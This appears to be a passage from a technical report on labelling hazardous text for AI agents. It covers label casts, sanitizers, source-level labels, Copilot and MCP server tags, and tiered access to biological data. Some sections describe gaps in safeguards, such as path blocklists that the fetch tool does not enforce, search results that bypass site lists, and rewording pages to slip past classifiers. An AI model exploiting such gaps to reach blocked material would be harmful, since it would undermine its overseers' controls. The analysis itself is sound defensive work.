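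APPA has a separate mechanism, called a cast, for texts that arrive without a label. A cast is a rule or classifier that the administrator registers beforehand. The framework marks an unlabeled text "unknown" and lets the agent continue until an action depends on the missing label. A cast then assigns one, or the framework blocks the action if no cast applies. A cast can't loosen a label that the context already has or assign one more permissive than a preset ceiling. If the ceiling for web pages is "suspicious", a classifier fooled by a web page still can't mark it as trusted.

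The ceiling works well for trust because an administrator can set it without reading any web pages. It would work for hazards only if the administrator could set a safe limit for a whole group of texts in advance. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a framework with casts never permits an action that complete labelling would forbid, as long as each cast is at least as strict as the correct label. A hazard classifier that misses one dangerous page in ten doesn't meet that condition.

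Casts also happen too late if the label is meant to control what the model reads. APPA lets unlabelled text into the context and finds its label when an action requires it. To control reading, the framework has to assign the label before the text goes in.

### Checking a fact or judging the meaning again

Software can often check a fact that justifies endorsing a text as trusted. Mail servers can verify that an email came from the domain in its sender address, as Costa and colleagues note. ELBA can enforce a rule that every entry in a bibliography comes from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can produce data of the type "trusted". The function that writes the bibliography accepts only that type, so the model can sort and select entries but can't add invented ones.

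Each of these checks tests a narrow fact, and every correct program gets the same result, though passing doesn't prove that an email is honest or that an entry is correct. No comparable fact shows that a page is harmless. A digital signature could prove that the security office had cleared the approvals page for payment agents, but someone in that office would still have had to judge what the page enables. Saebo and colleagues' experts often disagreed on similar questions.

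It may also be unclear who should approve a release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a defence for personal records in which people can consent to the release of their own data. Someone who shares their own diagnosis takes most of the risk, but the author of a water plant's manual can't consent on behalf of everyone who drinks the water, so a company would have to give some official that authority.

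The same defence has a release checker that avoids part of the problem. When the agent tries to message someone who isn't on the approved list, a separate model receives only the protected records and the message. It answers "safe" or "blocked", with no explanation that might reveal what the records contain. It may answer "safe" only if nothing in the message derives from the records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proves that no protected information reaches an unauthorised person unless this checker makes a mistake. In tests with eight attacks, at most 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

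Comparing a message with a few known records is easier than deciding whether a text is dangerous. The labels on the records come from ownership, so the checker doesn't have to decide what is sensitive. With hazard labels, the same design could keep an agent from passing a dangerous page on to its user, if the checker may read the page. But the rule against passing on anything derived from the page would also block the answer the employee wanted, "your invoice needs a second signature". To make exceptions for harmless details, the checker would again have to judge what the text means.

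The checker also does little against a harmful action that doesn't repeat the text. It could compare a $39,000 payment with the approvals page and detect that the amount is just under the limit, but many legitimate invoices are also for $39,000.

A wrongly lowered hazard label is also harder to correct than a wrongly endorsed email. After an email is wrongly endorsed, the framework can still refuse a payment to an unknown account or ask a person to confirm it. But the hazardous text enters the context with an ordinary label, so nothing triggers the later checks.

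If the restricted items are short facts, the company may not need to lower the page's label. APPA also allows sanitizers, programs that replace a text with a cleaned version under a label fixed in advance. A sanitizer could use the company's list of restricted items to remove the payment limit and the deputies' names from the approvals page. The agent could then read that large payments need a second signature and explain the delay to the employee. People would judge only once which items belong on the list, but the program would still have to recognise those items in every form, including "forty thousand dollars" and "twice the travel budget".

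## Can the source stand in for the meaning?

A company could avoid judging pages one at a time by giving a hazard label to a whole source, such as a database, a folder or a website. The finance office, for example, could put the approvals page and similar pages into a folder called "Payment controls" and restrict that folder for any agent that can make payments. The framework would then only have to look up where a page is stored:

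hazard(x) = label(source(x)).

This makes assignment mechanical again, as it is under GitHub's rules for public and private repositories. A new page gets its label when somebody saves it in the folder. The company also knows in advance what each agent won't be able to read, whereas it can't predict a classifier's false alarms.

People still have to judge meaning when they set up the folder and when they decide where to file a page, so their filing errors become labelling errors. If the minutes of a management meeting are filed outside the folder and mention the payment limit, an agent can read it there. The folder's label also blocks any harmless page filed in it, such as the bank's opening hours.

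For the diplomatic cables, the source was an imprecise guide to which ones were restricted. Flagging by sender and recipient alone caught 95% of the restricted cables, but about a third of the flags were wrong, which is only slightly better than flagging every cable.

A document's source can still indicate how far to trust a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues sampled the training documents their filter had removed. Most of the sampled documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, were probably false alarms, including one about protecting compiled software from reverse engineering. Most of those from Camel, another source, contained biology related to the target.

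### Source lists already in use

Microsoft lets administrators hide whole sites in SharePoint, its document storage system, from Copilot. Office 365 IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing Documents in Its Responses* (2025) recommends this for protecting many sites at once, but points out that sensitive files in other sites need their own protection.

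The alternative is to rely on labels that people have already put on individual documents. According to Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services*, this is more precise than restricting Copilot's search to selected sites. A label can also stay with a file when somebody moves it. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the block on labelled Office files was due to extend to all storage locations, including users' own devices, from April 2026. The framework can still work mechanically, but somebody has to label each document.

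Anthropic's *Server tools* describes how developers can list either the websites that Claude models may visit or those they may not. An organisation can set its own list, which the settings for a single request can narrow but not widen.

Such lists can be less precise than they look. A developer can restrict Claude's search tool to one section of a website, but the tool that fetches pages compares only the domain. If a developer blocks "example.com/attacks", Claude can still fetch the pages in that section. A list also applies only to the tools that check it. Anthropic explains that in Claude's desktop software, the list of permitted sites applies to fetching pages but not to web searches that run on the model provider's computers. Text from a site outside the list could still reach the model in search results.

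### Restricted databases for trusted users

A source label can also give some users more access, as in O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion of a separate database that a model may consult only for trusted users. The framework would then need two checks:

hazard(x) ⊑ clearance(user) and hazard(x) ⊑ clearance(model).

A trusted virologist passes the first check, which deals with misuse by users. The second check is still necessary if the company is worried about what the model itself might do, especially when the model can operate laboratory equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends safeguards for the whole system, in addition to safeguards on the model, when agents connect to biological databases or equipment. The framework would also have to keep an agent's notes from a trusted session out of later sessions with other users.

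Verifying users is a practical obstacle. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends opening some restricted material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It notes that other fields can already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has systematically deployed this for AI biosecurity.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for biological data. The levels are meant to control what data developers can use to train biological models, but a database for agents could use them too.

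| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals or plants | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on which species certain animal viruses can infect | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on how readily viruses spread among humans or evade immunity | Approval for each use |
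| 4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known viruses | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records in a system called OpenSAFELY.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to local judgement. They criticise US policies that ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet they define their levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system, so someone still has to predict the harm. They propose that an expert board replace these definitions with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. People would then check data against a list, as they do with a classification guide, instead of predicting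 the harm themselves.

The type of data may also be a poor guide to what a model can do with it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will reproduce, without the experimental measurements that the higher levels protect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which the protein model ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed the relevant sequences from its training data.

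The proposal covers only newly created data, because a restricted database does little to protect knowledge that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak. Lifting them is easier with source labels, since one change applies to every document in the collection.

### Tags that a tool's server declares

Agents often get text from tools that other companies run, so the framework may lack information about what a source contains. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring each MCP server to declare what its tools can do and how confidential and trustworthy their data is. The tags can also express uncertainty. A calendar server could tag an event title "yes", "no" or "unsure" for containing personal information, and "unsure" could make the framework ask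 the user.

A server could declare hazards in the same format, such as with a "helps bypass payment controls" tag. A tag attached to the tool is a source label, so a handbook search tool would give the parking page and the approvals page the same tag. Tagging each result instead would require someone at the server to judge every page.

"Unsure" is a sensible value for hazard labels because experts often disagree, but asking the user is a poor way to resolve it. A user who hasn't read the page can't judge what it would enable, and if the label is meant to prevent misuse by users, the user is the wrong person to ask. A better approach would be to send the question to someone like a financial controller, or to treat "unsure" as restricted until somebody has checked.

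Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for checking formal models. The checker quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data into an email when there were no policies, and found none among the sequences it could explore once policies were added. But the researchers took the labels as given, so the test doesn't show whether real servers would label their data correctly.

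Doshi and colleagues accept that a company would need some reason, such as certification, to trust the tags from servers in an open market. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog listed a draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity tags. The protocol treats its existing tags as hints, because a server's operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The protocol's group that discusses tags has not settled whether to add them to individual results.

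A cautious framework could accept an unknown server's tag only when the tag makes a label stricter. It would restrict a page tagged "hazardous" but ignore the tag "ordinary". A malicious server could still disable an agent's tools by tagging harmless pages as hazardous, but it couldn't use its tags to get a dangerous page admitted.

### Four rules for one invented company

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous. Two sources together hold 1,000 of the documents, including 90 of the hazardous ones. The company also has a classifier with 90% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate in every source.

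| Block a document if | Hazardous documents blocked | Harmless documents blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from one of the two sources | 90 | 910 | 9% |
| The classifier flags it | 90 | 149 | 38% |
| Either is true | 99 | 1,045 | 9% |
| Both are true | 81 | 14 | 86% |

Blocking a document when either signal flags it catches all 90 hazardous documents in the two sources and 9 of the 10 elsewhere. It also wrongly blocks all 910 harmless documents in the two sources and 1.5% of the 8,990 harmless ones elsewhere.

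Filtering by source alone catches no more than the classifier and blocks six times as many harmless documents, so a company with a classifier this good has little reason to rely on it. But if the classifier's false positive rate were 10%, the classifier would wrongly block 990 documents, and filtering by source would do slightly better.

The best of the other three rules depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless block. If a miss is less than about 15 times as bad, requiring both signals is best. If it is between about 15 and about 100 times as bad, using the classifier alone is best. Above that, blocking on either signal is best, until a miss is so much worse that the company should block everything.

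These figures probably overstate how well the rule requiring both signals works. Harmless pages in a folder on payment controls resemble the dangerous ones, so the classifier would make more mistakes there. Suppose it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless documents in the two sources, and its total number of false flags stayed the same. Requiring both signals would then block 91 harmless documents instead of 14, and precision would fall to 47%. Blocking on either signal would block 968 harmless documents, slightly fewer than before.

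The rules also differ in how easily someone can get around them. If the framework blocks a page only when both signals are present, an employee can unblock it either by moving it to another folder or by rewording it until the classifier misses it. If either signal is enough to block the page, the employee has to do both.

### A minimum label that a classifier can only raise

A framework can let the source set a minimum and allow the classifier to make the label stricter but never looser:

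label(x) = source(x) ⊔ classifier(x).

A join is at least as strict as each of its parts, so source(x) ⊑ label(x). A page in the "Payment controls" folder therefore stays restricted even if the classifier is wrong about it. A dangerous page in an ordinary folder is protected only if the classifier flags it.

With only two levels, this is the same as blocking on either signal, so the invented company would needlessly block 1,045 documents. A middle level reduces that number. Suppose every document from the two sources gets at least the label "limited", which lets an agent read the document but turns off its payment tool afterward. A flag from the classifier raises any document to "restricted", which the agent can't read.

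| Final label | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 90 | 149 |
| Limited | 9 | 896 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 8,855 |

An agent that only answers questions now loses 149 harmless documents instead of 1,045. An agent that makes payments benefits less. If it read ten random documents from the whole collection, it would have about a 61% chance of losing its payment tool. If its work never involved the two sources, it would lose nothing under the minimum label.

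Microsoft sells something close to this design for confidential files. An administrator can give a SharePoint library a default label. Microsoft describes this as a minimum level of protection that applies regardless of what the files contain, and recommends adding labels based on content. By default, automatic labelling can replace a lower automatic label but not a higher one.

However, the library's label isn't a true minimum. A file that an employee has manually marked "General" keeps that label even in a library whose default is "Confidential". The default also doesn't apply to files that were in the library before the administrator set it, and a newly uploaded file may have no label for a few minutes. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 administrators could also let automatic labelling remove labels from files that no longer meet the criteria, though this is off by default. To guarantee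 a minimum label, a company would have to leave that option off and stop employees from choosing a lower one.

If software can only raise labels, people have to release the harmless documents. In the invented company, blocking on either signal would leave 1,144 documents to review, or about 38 hours of work at two minutes each. If 5% of the documents changed every month, the company could easily handle the extra monthly review of about 57 documents, which would take less than two hours.

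The open web is much too large for this kind of review. A false positive rate of 1.5% across the 400 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would produce about 6 million false flags and 200,000 hours of review. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that review can be slow even with far fewer cases, since US committees that decide on access to genetic data can take months. They want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

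Reviewers can also undo the protection. If a single reviewer wrongly released 10% of the hazardous documents, about 89 of the 99 would stay blocked, slightly fewer than the classifier blocks alone. Requiring two reviewers to agree before releasing a document would keep about 98 blocked if their mistakes were independent, but would nearly double the work.
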